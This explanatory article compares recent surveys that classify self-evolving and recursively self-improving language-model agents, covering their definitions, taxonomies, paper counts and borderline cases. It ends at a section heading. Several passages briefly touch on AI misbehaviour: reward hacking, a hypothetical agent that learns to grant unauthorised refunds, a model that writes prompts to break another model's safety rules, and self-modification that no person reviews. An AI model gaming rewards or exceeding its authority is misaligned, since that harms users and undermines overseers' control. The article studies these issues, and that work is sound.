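# How machine-learning surveys classify self-evolving and self-improving AI agents

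## Language-model agents and the surveys that classify how they change

A self-evolving agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that changes itself based on its own experience to perform better later. It may change the model or the instructions, stored notes, tools and program code that surround the model. Researchers have proposed many methods for doing this since about 2022, under names like self-refinement, self-play and self-reward, and since 2024 other researchers have written surveys that collect and classify them. Some surveys group the methods by which part changes, others by when it changes or what information drives the change, and a few by who approves it. Several use the stronger term "recursive self-improvement" instead, usually for improvement that also makes a system better at producing further improvements.

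### What an agent consists of

Every agent is built on a foundation model, a neural network trained on a very large amount of text and often images. The network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) consider a model an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and memory, but not when it runs once without them.

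A coding agent shows how the loop works. A user submits a bug report. Control code combines standing instructions, the report and a list of commands the model may request into a text, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to open a file. The control code opens the file, adds its contents to the text and calls the model again. The next output may be an edit, and the one after that may be a command to run the project's tests. If a test fails, the control code adds the error message to the text for the next call. The loop runs until the tests pass or a stopping rule ends it.

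Everything in this example apart from the weights belongs to the scaffold. The standing instructions are the prompt. The commands for opening files and running tests are tools; another agent might have a web browser or a company database instead. Memory holds what the agent has read and done. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) divides it into short-term memory, which disappears when the task ends, and long-term memory, which carries over to later tasks. Control code assembles the text for each call, carries out the commands and applies the stopping rule. Many engineers now call the scaffold a "harness". *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes the newer word but keeps "scaffold" to stress that these structures can be modified.

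Fang and colleagues add two modules to the list. The perception module turns images, sound or other input into a form the model can process, and the planning module splits a job into smaller steps. Often the model does the planning itself, without a separate program. It writes a plan as text, the control code feeds that text back to it, and it revises the plan as results come in.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an agent system more formally, as Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}). Γ is the architecture, meaning the control flow within one agent or the arrangement of several cooperating agents. Each node i has a model ψᵢ, a context Cᵢ and a set of tools Wᵢ. The components are indexed by node because one system may chain several models, each with its own prompt and tools. Context here includes both prompt and memory, whereas Ren and colleagues list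 memory separately, so "context" may have a narrower meaning in another survey.

### Three ways of learning

The repair described above changed the user's program but not the agent. Suppose the agent wasted an hour because the project's tests run only after an unusual setup command. It will waste another hour tomorrow unless it retains something from today's work. Gao and colleagues connect their classes to three learning methods that predate self-evolving agents, and each offers a way to avoid repeating the delay.

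In-context learning changes a model's output through the text in front of the model, without changing its weights. If that text contains the line "run the setup command before testing", the probabilities of the next fragments shift so that the output reflects the advice. The effect lasts only as long as the line stays in the text, so the scaffold has to save the line and reinsert it for similar jobs. This takes little compute, and a person can read the note and delete it if it is wrong.

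Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights using examples, each a question x with a desired answer y. For every weight, an algorithm computes which small change would make the desired answer more probable and applies it, repeating this over many examples. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁), where the yᵢ are the successive fragments of the desired answer. In our case, the examples might be records of past repairs in which the agent ran the setup command first. After training, the agent no longer needs a note about the command, but what it learned can't be removed by deleting a line of text, as a note can.

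Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it uses a score instead of a desired answer. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a reward r, and the algorithm tries to raise the expected reward by adjusting the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. A coding agent might receive 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. Attempts that include the setup command would score higher, so the model would come to run it more often without anyone having described the habit.

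These three do not cover every case. An agent that rewrites its own control code, for example, leaves its weights unchanged but changes more than the text it is given. Gao and colleagues include such cases by treating architecture as one of the things that can change, and by adding population-based methods, in which variants of an agent compete and the better ones are used to produce the next generation.

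None of the three makes an agent self-evolving either, since engineers have long used all of them to train models from the outside. The surveys share a concern about this dependence on engineers. *A Systematic Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning on human examples can be no better than the examples. It also argues that reinforcement learning usually relies on rewards that people define, which are often sparse and open to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta had already trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion fragments of text, and that adding more might not improve models much further. It cites as a hopeful precedent AlphaZero, the game-playing program that surpassed its predecessor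 AlphaGo by playing against itself with no labelled data.

Go is only a partial precedent. Its rules determine who won, so self-play always ends in a reliable score, but no such rule exists for a customer-service conversation. Xiang and colleagues therefore conclude that open-ended tasks need environments deliberately designed to return equally reliable feedback.

### What a taxonomy is for

Chen, Wang and Qu list eight terms that begin with "self-": self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-train, self-evolve and self-verify. Each term names a mechanism but does not specify how extensive the change is. In this vocabulary, a model that rereads its draft and fixes an error is self-improving, and so is an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Ren and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which closely related mechanisms have different labels and readers miss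 the similarity.

A taxonomy deals with both problems by classifying methods by which part changes, when it changes and what information drives the change, rather than by name. Each of these questions has a handful of possible answers. Two methods with the same set of answers deserve comparison, whatever their inventors called them. A set of answers that matches no existing method may be an idea that nobody has tried, and finding such ideas is the main use that Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) have in mind in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*. They also warn against classifying too coarsely, since two methods that both revise an agent's code can still differ in who proposes the revisions, how they reuse earlier versions and what feedback decides which revisions stay.

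A method's place in a survey's classification describes how the method operates, not whether it works. Readers can easily mistake a table full of methods for evidence that those methods succeed.

### Two schemes that describe a cycle

Most of the surveys sort methods by questions of this kind. The earliest survey and one of the two that followed in the summer of 2025 instead describe a sequence of steps that a system repeats.

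In April 2024, Tao and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba published a sequence for self-evolution that mainly concerns language models and secondarily agents. It starts from an objective, written as the pair Eₜ = (Aₜ, Dₜ), where t is the round number. A is an ability, such as reasoning, mathematics, coding or role-play, and D is the direction in which that ability should change. In their example, "reasoning accuracy improving", reasoning is the ability and better accuracy is the direction. Separating the two is useful because one ability can change in several directions. A developer might, for instance, want reasoning that is equally accurate but takes fewer steps. Once the objective is set, each round has four phases.

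1. Experience acquisition. The model takes on tasks Tₜ suited to the objective, produces solutions Yₜ and receives feedback Fₜ from an environment. In some methods the model also generates the tasks.
2. Experience refinement. The system throws out solutions that are wrong and repairs those that are merely imperfect. What remains is a cleaner set of tasks and solutions.
3. Updating. The cleaned material changes the model, either in-weight, through training, or in-context, through text that later calls will include.
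4. Evaluation. A test in an external environment measures the new version, and the result shapes the next objective, Eₜ₊₁.

STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits these phases well. The model receives questions with known answers and writes out a chain of reasoning for each (acquisition). The system keeps the chains that end in the right answer. Where the model failed, the system gives it the answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there (refinement). Fine-tuning on the chains it keeps changes the weights (updating), and accuracy on test questions measures the model's progress (evaluation). Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, follows a similar cycle without changing the weights. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, and the scaffold stores it and adds it to the model's context for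 the next attempt. Tao and colleagues classify STaR as in-weight updating and Reflexion as in-context updating, a distinction that separates much of the literature.

Evaluation comes after the update and is used to choose the next goal. The second phase filters only data, never the finished model, so the cycle has no step for reversing a bad update. Two and a half years later, Zhou, Yu and colleagues instead divided the round into three functions: one generates a candidate version, a second gathers feedback on it, and a third decides what to retain. The third function matters a great deal for a system that runs unattended, because without it a harmful change becomes the starting point of the next round.

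Tao and colleagues also give two accounts of where objectives come from. They call objectives predefined, but they also describe models that set their own goals from feedback. In STaR, at least, people chose both halves of the pair.

Fang and colleagues, a group led from the University of Glasgow, published their survey in August 2025. Tao's loop has four phases, while theirs has four components: system inputs, the agent system, the environment and optimisers. Their example of a system in a changing world is a customer-service agent. The system inputs are what it has to work with, such as a description of the job and a set of customer questions. The agent system is the model with its prompt, memory and tools, or several such agents together. It acts in the environment, here the conversations and the company's software, and receives feedback, perhaps that its answers about a new product were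 wrong. An optimiser uses this feedback to change part of the agent system, for instance by rewriting the prompt or adding a note to memory. The changed system then handles the next questions.

This scheme improves on Tao's because its loop covers the whole system, not only the model. It also names the optimiser as a separate component, whereas Tao's phases include updating without specifying what carries it out. A reader can therefore ask what does the updating and whether the optimiser itself ever changes.

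Fang and colleagues describe a four-stage history that ends with the loop. In the first stage, model offline pretraining, developers train a model on a fixed body of text and deploy it without further changes. The second, model online adaptation, allows changes after deployment, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from people's ratings. In the third, multi-agent orchestration, several models exchange messages, divide the work or debate one another, while their weights stay fixed. In the fourth, multi-agent self-evolution, a population of agents keeps revising its prompts, memory, tool use and patterns of cooperation in response to feedback from the environment.

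These stages are a little too tidy as a history. The third stage adds more agents but drops the second stage's changes to the weights, so it is only partly an advance. The final stage's label also leaves out single agents that improve themselves, although Fang and colleagues devote one of the three main branches of their survey to them. The stages are more useful for distinguishing between updating a model and coordinating several models, which a given system may do separately or together.

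The survey's best-known element is probably its Three Laws of Self-Evolving AI Agents, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first, Endure, requires an agent to stay safe and stable during any modification. The second, Excel, requires it to preserve or improve its performance on existing tasks, subject to the first law. The third, Evolve, requires it to be able to optimise its own components as tasks, environments or resources change, subject to the first two. If the customer-service agent learned to settle complaints faster by granting unauthorised refunds, the change would violate Endure. A change that taught it the new product but made it forget the old ones would violate Excel.

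The laws rank aims but include no test of whether a modification is safe, and most of the practical difficulty lies in finding one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems remain far from safe, open-ended self-evolution, and they call full autonomy a long-term goal.

### Surveys that ask questions

Gao and colleagues released their survey in July 2025, a few weeks before Fang's, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026. It classifies work by the four questions in its title: what, when, how and where to evolve. "What" divides into the four parts of their formal inventory. "When" separates change during a task from change between tasks. "How" covers the signals and procedures that produce a change, and "where" covers the field of use, either general or specialised, with examples including coding, finance, medicine and education. They describe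 the work as the first systematic survey of self-evolving agents, arguing that Tao and colleagues had studied the models and not the whole agent. They also present it as a guide to a field whose boundaries were still unsettled. Later surveys' schemes are defined in relation to this one.

Ren and colleagues, writing in July 2026, classify methods by what they modify, which is either the model or the scaffold, and by where the signal for the modification comes from. They expect changes to the model's weights to be slower and lasting, and changes to the scaffold to be faster and easier to undo. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-modifying programs since 1987, is a co-author, and the survey is the only one of the group with a serious history. That history starts with the method of least squares, long before I. J. Good speculated about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and much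 of it covers Schmidhuber's own papers. It is useful in places. For example, EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, could edit its own problem-solving rules, but its success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed the rules that led nowhere. The survey also compares itself with other surveys in a table of eight emphases, where it is the only one to receive full marks on all eight.

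*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, August 2026) covers only agents that write and repair software, where tests, error messages and stored earlier versions give unusually concrete evidence of what happened. The agent and its product are both made of code, so a change to one is easily mistaken for a change to the other. Zhou, Hu and colleagues treat a better patch as a change to the product, and count the agent as evolved only if something it retains improves its later work. They sort what an agent retains by depth, starting with assets such as memory, skills, tools and context, followed by architecture and then the model's weights. Deeper changes can affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse, though they add that depth does not guarantee benefit.

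All the schemes so far assume that the agent changes while its environment stays fixed. Xiang and colleagues, most of them at Xiamen University, questioned this assumption in February 2026. They distinguish evolution centred on the model, evolution centred on the environment, and the joint evolution of both. They expect joint evolution to matter most because an agent eventually learns all it can from a fixed set of tasks. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) surveys only joint evolution. It counts a system only if at least two of its parts adapt and each keeps changing the conditions the other faces; exchanging messages is not enough. In one of its standard cases, one model writes prompts meant to break another model's safety rules, and the other learns to refuse them. Each model's successes give the other new examples to learn from. The survey's three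 stages begin with agents evolving together, then add their environments, and finally add the rules of evolution themselves.

Only Chen, Wang and Qu (July 2026) make human control over these changes a main axis, classifying systems by how far a person still reviews the changes. Their other axis is what a system improves, and its four categories differ from those in the other surveys: the system's behaviour in deployment, its trained policy (the way it selects actions, as fixed by training), the evaluator that judges it, or the process of AI research itself. The evaluator has its own category because "better" has no meaning without a way to measure it. Evaluators include proof checkers, sets of tests, models acting as judges and human readers, and their reliability varies widely.

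*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, by Wu, Xu and colleagues, was posted on 30 September 2026 and has almost the same title as the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu. Wu and colleagues organise the field around two overlapping goals, the automated design of AI infrastructure and the repair and optimisation of existing systems. For each method, they describe what is updated, what feedback is used, what later versions inherit and how much control remains outside the system. They also assess results more fully than most surveys do. They conclude that existing studies show systems retaining useful changes and, in limited settings, becoming better at producing the next ones, but do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

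The newest and most fine-grained of these schemes comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues, whose survey is dated 9 October 2026. It describes each method by nine choices in four groups: what the update targets, how the system organises successive versions, when updates happen and how widely they apply, and how feedback determines what is kept. Nine dimensions are hard to remember, but they suit a reader who wants to record the details of a particular system.

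### How large and how new the literature is

Chen, Wang and Qu give the best available measure of the field's size. They searched arXiv, where most machine-learning papers first appear, for work from 2024 to 2026. They found 871 papers by searching on seven themes and another 379 by searching on topics the first round had covered thinly, for a total of 1,250. Of these, 393 concern improvement during deployment, 340 improvement through training, 318 evaluators and 139 automated research. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

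They report that 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, or more than 900 in roughly half a year. In the first round of searches alone, the number of papers per quarter rose from fewer than ten in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of this apparent growth may come from how the search was done. The three authors call the corpus a sample, not a census, and say that capping the depth of each query favours recent papers in busy areas. They leave the second round out of the growth curve because it leaned towards recent work by design. The effect may be visible in the categories. Evaluators, one of the topics the second round targeted, have the highest share of 2026 papers, at 82%, while theory, limits and safety have the lowest, at 57%. The caps in the first round still affect the curve, so its steepness is less reliable than its direction, which is hardly in doubt.

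The classification is also approximate. Keyword rules applied to titles and abstracts sorted most of the papers, and one person checked and corrected the results. About 54 of the 379 papers from the second round were peripheral. They remain in the counts, but the survey cites none of them as evidence. The median paper was months old, so citation counts were close to zero and could not show which work mattered. Frontier companies publish only part of their work, so the corpus has the least coverage where the systems are probably most advanced. The survey's queries and the category of every paper are public, so readers can check the classification.

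*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) is more an audit of evidence than a survey of methods. Its search, closed in October 2026, found 173 records, and the authors read the full text of the 114 studies that qualified. The larger corpus, which relied on keywords in abstracts, shows where research is active, while this smaller one shows what the experiments in a defined group of papers tested.

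The number of surveys is further evidence of growth, and it does not depend on query settings. One appeared in 2024, two in the summer of 2025, and at least a dozen between February and October 2026, counting those that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite. In August 2026, Wu, Lyu and colleagues drew on hundreds of studies in *AI4AI Survey* to ask whether AI can improve AI. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) covers learning while a system is in use. Microsoft's Sico Team sorted roughly 300 papers along three axes in *Agentic Evolution*. Few of these groups adopted an earlier survey's categories unchanged, so surveys meant to clarify a confused vocabulary have also added new terms to it.

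### Which survey to use

The table below compares the main schemes on four questions. "Yes" means the survey uses the question as an organising principle, and "partly" means the question comes up within another category.

| Survey | What changes? | When? | By what signal? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, April 2024 | Partly: weights or context | No | Yes: feedback and its refinement | No |
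| Gao and colleagues, July 2025 | Yes: model, context, tools, architecture | Yes: during or between tasks | Yes, under "how" | No |
| Fang and colleagues, August 2025 | Yes: components of one or several agents | No | Yes: feedback from the environment | No; safety ranks first as a principle |
| Xiang and colleagues, February 2026 | Yes: model, environment or both | Partly: at use or in training | Partly | No |
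| Ren and colleagues, July 2026 | Yes: model or scaffold | No | Yes: origin of the signal | No |
| Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026 | Yes: behaviour, policy, evaluator, research | Partly: deployment or training | Yes: strength of the evaluator | Yes |
| Zhou, Hu and colleagues, August 2026 | Yes: assets, architecture, weights | Yes: time of adoption | Yes: evidence from coding | Partly, for commercial products |
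| Zong and colleagues, August 2026 | Yes: which parts change together | Partly | Partly | No |
| Wu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026 | Yes: six kinds of target | Partly: what later versions inherit | Yes: feedback | Partly: external control |
| Zhou, Yu and colleagues, October 2026 | Yes: weights or five kinds of other resource | Yes: phase and frequency | Yes: source and form | Partly: the rule for acceptance |

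The last column has the fewest entries, which matters to readers interested in overseeing these systems. An acceptance rule defines what a change must achieve before the system keeps it, but not whether a person reviews the change. The place to start on human review is Chen, Wang and Qu.

Gao and colleagues are still the best introduction, because they ask plain questions that most later authors take as given. Tao and colleagues wrote before agents dominated the field, but they give the clearest account of how a model produces its own training data, and someone studying a training pipeline can still begin there. Fang and colleagues suit readers who work with several cooperating agents or in a specialised field such as biomedicine or finance. Ren and colleagues are more useful to an engineer choosing between retraining a model and rewriting its prompts, and Zhou, Hu and colleagues to one building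 coding agents. For cases where the tasks or opponents change along with the agent, Xiang and colleagues take a broad view of the subject, while Zong and colleagues take a stricter one.

For readers who doubt the claims of success, Wu, Xu and colleagues give standards of evidence, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng report how often studies meet them. Zhou, Yu and colleagues come closest to providing a single form for recording a real system, if one adds a line for the human reviewer.

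## Deciding whether a system counts as self-evolving

Surveys disagree about which systems count as self-evolving. For example, when a model rereads its draft and corrects a mistake, one survey counts that as self-improvement and another as ordinary work on the task. Gao and colleagues give the fullest formal definition.

### Gao's formal definition

The definition starts with the environment, which is everything the agent deals with, including the user. The survey models it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of acting step by step while seeing only part of the situation. It has eight elements, E = (G, S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ):

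- G is the set of possible goals. One goal g might be to fix a particular bug.
- S is the set of states the environment can be in, such as the contents of every file on a computer.
- A is the set of actions: writing out reasoning, looking something up or calling a tool.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a, g) is the feedback on that action given the goal, either a number or a written comment.
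- Ω is the set of things the agent can observe, such as text in a terminal.
- O(o′ | s, a) is the probability that the agent observes o′ next.
- γ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The rest of the definition does not use it.

A task 𝒯 is an environment together with a goal. The agent system from the previous section is Π = (Γ, {ψᵢ}, {Cᵢ}, {Wᵢ}), where Γ is the architecture and ψᵢ, Cᵢ and Wᵢ are the model, context and tools at node i. Each node has a policy that gives the probability of every possible next action after an observation. The policy's parameters are θᵢ = (ψᵢ, Cᵢ). In most of machine learning, θ refers only to the weights, but here it also includes the context, so adding a line to memory formally changes the policy, just as retraining does.

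Working on a task produces a trajectory τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …), the record of observations and actions, and some feedback r. The feedback may come from the environment or from inside the system, for instance from the model's own confidence. A self-evolving strategy is a function f that turns all this into a new system:

f(Π, τ, r) = Π′ = (Γ′, {ψᵢ′}, {Cᵢ′}, {Wᵢ′})

The primes mark the new versions, some of which may be identical to the old. Over a sequence of tasks the strategy produces a sequence of systems, Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ). A utility function U(Π, 𝒯) scores a system on a task and may take account of speed or robustness as well as success. The designer's aim is to find the f that maximises the total:

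U(Π₀, 𝒯₀) + U(Π₁, 𝒯₁) + … + U(Πₙ, 𝒯ₙ)

A coding agent might start with one model, a prompt, an empty memory and tools for editing files and running tests. Its first task is to fix a bug in a project whose tests need a running database. The agent edits the code and runs the tests, but mistakes the connection error for a fault in its edit, runs out of steps and scores 0. Under the strategy f, the model then reviews the trajectory and saves one line to memory: start the database before testing. Π₁ differs from Π₀ only in that line. The agent solves the next two tasks, which come from similar projects. It fails the fourth because that project's tests start their own database, which conflicts with the one the agent has just started.

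With f, the agent's total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Without f, it would have failed the first three tasks and solved the fourth, for a total of 1. The strategy therefore gives a higher total on this sequence, although it made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Two more tasks like the fourth would have reversed the result.

The sum registers such damage only when a task happens to expose it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, use a stricter objective, which scores every version of the agent on all K families of tasks, whichever family it is currently working on:

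J(π) = (J₁(π) + … + J_K(π)) / K

Here Jₖ is the agent's expected reward on family k. In the example, the lesson raises the agent's score on one of the two families from 0 to 1 and lowers its score on the other from 1 to 0, so the average stays at 0.5. Gao's sum suits someone who cares only about the jobs that actually arrive. The average is better for judging whether the agent has become more capable in general.

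Neither objective shows whether the agent changed itself. The equation turns Π, τ and r into Π′, but it also holds if a person reads the log and types the line about the database into memory, or if the function returns Π unchanged. The definition therefore needs conditions beyond the equation.

### Experience, persistence and initiative

Gao and colleagues' use of the equation, and their comparisons with older methods, suggest three criteria. The agent's own experience should drive the change, because the inputs to f are the agent's trajectory and the feedback on it. The change should last at least into the next task, because the new system goes on to that task. The agent should also take some initiative in its learning, because the survey contrasts self-evolving agents, which explore actively, with methods that mostly receive knowledge passively. Requiring initiative excludes the helpful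 person with the log, and it would also exclude standard distillation, in which engineers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. That boundary is not sharp, since the survey has a section on agents that learn from other agents' demonstrations. The survey also doesn't apply the persistence criterion strictly, since its examples include Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its draft and keeps nothing afterwards.

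Initiative is also a matter of degree. The database agent has little, because engineers decided that it should review its failures and that only its memory could change. An agent that chose when to review its work and which parts of itself to modify would have more. Readers who agree on the facts about a system could still disagree about whether it has enough initiative to count as self-evolving.

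### Three other definitions

Ren and colleagues separate an agent's configuration from its execution state. The configuration is 𝒜ₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), where θ now means the weights alone and Σ is the scaffold. The execution state holds the current plan, working memory and other temporary material that an agent normally discards when the task ends. Self-improvement is a change to the configuration:

𝒜ₜ₊₁ = 𝒰(𝒜₁:ₜ, ℰ(π; Σₜ, 𝒞ₜ))

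The agent carries out the procedure ℰ under its policy π in a task context 𝒞ₜ, producing a learning signal such as a trajectory, a critique or a proposed edit. The update operator 𝒰 (unrelated to Gao's utility U) then commits a change based on that signal. The change must be durable, but 𝒰 has access to all earlier versions, 𝒜₁:ₜ, and can restore one if the change turns out badly.

Under this definition, the database lesson counts once the scaffold has written it to long-term memory, but not if it exists only in a conversation that the scaffold later deletes. This makes the test fairly easy to apply, since an inspector can compare the stored configuration before and after. The definition also allows an external training program to adjust the weights and a separate reward model to score the attempts, provided the agent's own behaviour generated the data. The equation does not require 𝒜ₜ₊₁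 to perform better than 𝒜ₜ, so an agent that saves false lessons also satisfies it.

Chen, Wang and Qu use a different and mostly looser definition. They count a system as self-improving if it helps produce a better version of itself or of its own outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". The system's contribution can be slight, and a better output is enough even though, in their words, such gains "evaporate" when the episode ends. The label alone therefore conveys little, so the survey uses its two axes to distinguish systems. The definition is stricter than Ren's in one respect, because it requires improvement.

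Zhou, Hu and colleagues ask the most of a self-evolving coding agent. The change must affect an identifiable part of the agent, and the system must have generated it from coding experience. The agent must then keep the change and actually use it in later work; storage alone is not enough. Finally, using it must improve the agent's ability, reliability or efficiency, as shown by a comparison with the earlier version under similar conditions. They express the last requirement as an expected gain:

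ΔJₜ = E[s(𝒜ₜ₊₁, q; B) − s(𝒜ₜ, q; B)]

Here s is the score on a task q, E averages over the tasks on which the agent is supposed to reuse the change, and B is a budget that both versions share. Without a shared budget, an agent that only made more attempts could appear to have learned something. A separate quantity measures how much the update shifts the probabilities of the agent's actions, because an update can change behaviour without improving it, or can repeat advice the model would have followed anyway.

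The fourth condition excludes some real systems. CTIM-Rover added memories from earlier tasks to an existing repair agent, AutoCodeRover, but did not outperform it in the configurations its developers tested. They suspected that irrelevant memories had distracted the model. CTIM-Rover would satisfy Ren's definition because it makes lasting changes to its configuration based on its own experience, but it does not meet Zhou's. Under Zhou's definition, nobody can classify a system from its design alone, and a method may qualify on one set of tasks but not on another. Zhou, Hu and colleagues do not apply the fourth condition to self-evolving agents in general, which need only retain and reuse their updates.

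Some researchers also require the change to outlast a task. In Zhou's account, an agent may build a tool halfway through a repair and use it only to finish that repair. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, would not count this as evolution. Their definition excludes any agent that resets its memory at every task boundary, however sophisticated its reasoning within a task. They call it "pseudo-evolution" when an agent keeps solving familiar tasks almost from scratch, and they look for it by counting the tokens (fragments of text) that a model processes. When two agent frameworks repeated the same task, GenericAgent's token use fell by roughly 68%. OpenClaw's barely fell, and it rose when unrelated tasks came in between. Their success rates were similar, so a conventional test would have missed the difference. However, repeating one task is an easy test, because an agent can pass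 it with a saved procedure. The definition also requires what is learned to be kept in external memory, which excludes methods like STaR that store it in the model's weights.

### Four borderline cases

The table shows how the four surveys' definitions apply to borderline cases. Zhou, Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude draft revision, while Chen, Wang and Qu explicitly include it. The other verdicts are inferences from the wording of the definitions and, in Gao's case, from the three conditions above.

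| Case | Gao and colleagues | Ren and colleagues | Chen, Wang and Qu | Zhou, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model revises a draft answer | No, if the change must last until the next task, yet Self-Refine is among the examples | No, if nothing outlasts the task | Yes, if the draft improves | No: this is task solving |
| Engineers train a model on a separate teacher's outputs | No, if the agent must take the initiative | No | No, unless the student helps produce the training signal | No |
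| An agent saves lessons from a supplied stream of tasks | Yes, if choosing the lessons counts as initiative | Yes | Yes, if it gets better | Yes, if later coding measurably improves |
| A person rewrites the agent's prompt unaided | No | No | No | No |

The surveys disagree about whether an agent that revises its drafts is self-evolving, because they disagree about whether an agent's output is part of the agent. They also differ on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. Zhou, Hu and colleagues treat that search as task solving because the algorithms are its product. Chen, Wang and Qu count AlphaEvolve as self-evolving and point out that its discoveries sped up the matrix multiplications on which Google's AI systems run. A definition based only on changes to the agent itself makes the category clearer, but it can exclude a system that improves the infrastructure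 its successors will depend on.

On-policy self-distillation is harder to classify than ordinary distillation. One model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra information such as a reference solution. The student attempts a problem, and training moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's at each step of that attempt. Chen, Wang and Qu call this the most closed training loop in routine use. It would also meet Ren and colleagues' criterion, since the attempts come from the model's own policy. Gao's emphasis on active learning is harder to apply, because the model supplies the training signal but engineers decide that the training will happen.

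"Initiative" is also ambiguous for an agent that receives its tasks in a fixed order. Such an agent has no initiative if the word means choosing what to practise. But Gao's own objective starts with a given sequence of tasks, so being given tasks can hardly disqualify a system on that basis alone. A better test is whether the agent decides what to learn from each task. The database agent does, at least within the routine its engineers wrote, unlike a model that engineers update on labelled examples.

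Under all four definitions, a prompt edit doesn't count as self-evolution if a person makes it without the agent's involvement, but the classification changes once the agent takes part. If the agent drafts the new prompt and a person approves it, Zhou, Hu and colleagues count the change as self-evolution, and Chen, Wang and Qu have a category for it. Human approval therefore doesn't rule out self-evolution, and the classification depends on who generated the edit. That can be hard to determine when people supply the knowledge and the system writes the rule, as in one method in Zhou's survey that turns code reviewers' accepted comments into standing instructions for the agent.

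### Contrasts with older kinds of learning

Gao and colleagues also define self-evolving agents by contrast with three older paradigms. In curriculum learning, one of the three, one component measures how hard each training example is and another schedules the examples in order of difficulty. The dataset is fixed and only the weights change, whereas a self-evolving agent meets new tasks in a changing environment and can also alter its memory and tools.

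Model editing changes particular facts in a trained model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without changing the rest. Unlearning, a related technique, removes private or dangerous information. Both follow a procedure that the algorithm's designer fixed in advance, and neither changes an agent's memory or tools. A self-evolving agent, by contrast, can choose among different kinds of change in response to what it observes.

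Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, is the closest of the three. It also deals with a sequence of tasks, and it tries to balance plasticity, the ability to learn new things, against stability, the retention of old ones. According to the survey, it differs in that it typically updates only weights and mostly takes in knowledge passively, while self-evolving agents explore and may evaluate themselves. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) makes a similar distinction between classical methods, which treat memory as a static means of retaining knowledge, and an agent's memory, which must also keep track of users, procedures and the state of its interactions.

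A table in Gao's survey lists seven abilities for self-evolving agents, including active exploration and structural change, and only one of these, handling dynamic tasks, for lifelong learning. This comparison makes the newer field look better because it compares the combined abilities of all self-evolving agents with those of a single older technique. Few individual systems have all seven abilities. According to the survey, the memory system Mem0 evolves only memory, and the prompt optimiser SPO evolves only prompts.

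Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, is the central problem of lifelong learning, and changing the scaffold instead of the weights does not remove it either. Ren and colleagues are inconsistent on this, describing scaffold updates in one passage as free of the risk of forgetting and acknowledging in another that such updates do not eliminate it.

Experiments by Chen, Huang and colleagues support the second passage. The researchers kept the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash frozen and let three published methods revise its scaffold as the work changed. In one stream of tasks, the agent served users by calling software functions. The first 50 training tasks left out necessary details, so the agent had to ask the user for them. The next 50 supplied every detail and penalised needless questions. After the first block, the agent revised by GEPA, a method that rewrites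 part of the system prompt, scored 15.5 percentage points higher than the starting agent on tasks with missing details. After the second block, its lead on those tasks was 2.5 points.

ReasoningBank stores lessons separately and retrieves the one most similar to the current task, but its gain on the same tasks fell from 12.5 points to 4.5 because requests that looked alike called for opposite behaviour. Averaged over four streams, all three methods still finished ahead of the unmodified agent, by 1.4 to 3.7 points. GEPA finished 4.5 points ahead on the stream just described but 1.7 points behind on one that moved between three databases. By a standard like Zhou's, it would therefore count as self-evolving on the first stream but not on the second.

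## Identifying what changes: weights, prompts, memory, tools or architecture

Suppose a coding agent learns that it should start the database before running a project's tests. It might save the lesson as a note in memory or add it to its standing prompt. It might write a script that starts the database and then runs the tests, or change its control code to check for a running database before every test command. A training program might also adjust the model's weights until the agent is likely to start the database first. Any of these changes could help the agent next time, but they differ in the resources they require, how reliably the lesson takes effect and how easily someone can remove it.

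A method's update target is the part of the agent that it changes. Gao and colleagues formally divide an agent into four possible targets: model, context, tools and architecture. Context consists of prompts and memory, which methods change in quite different ways.

### Weights

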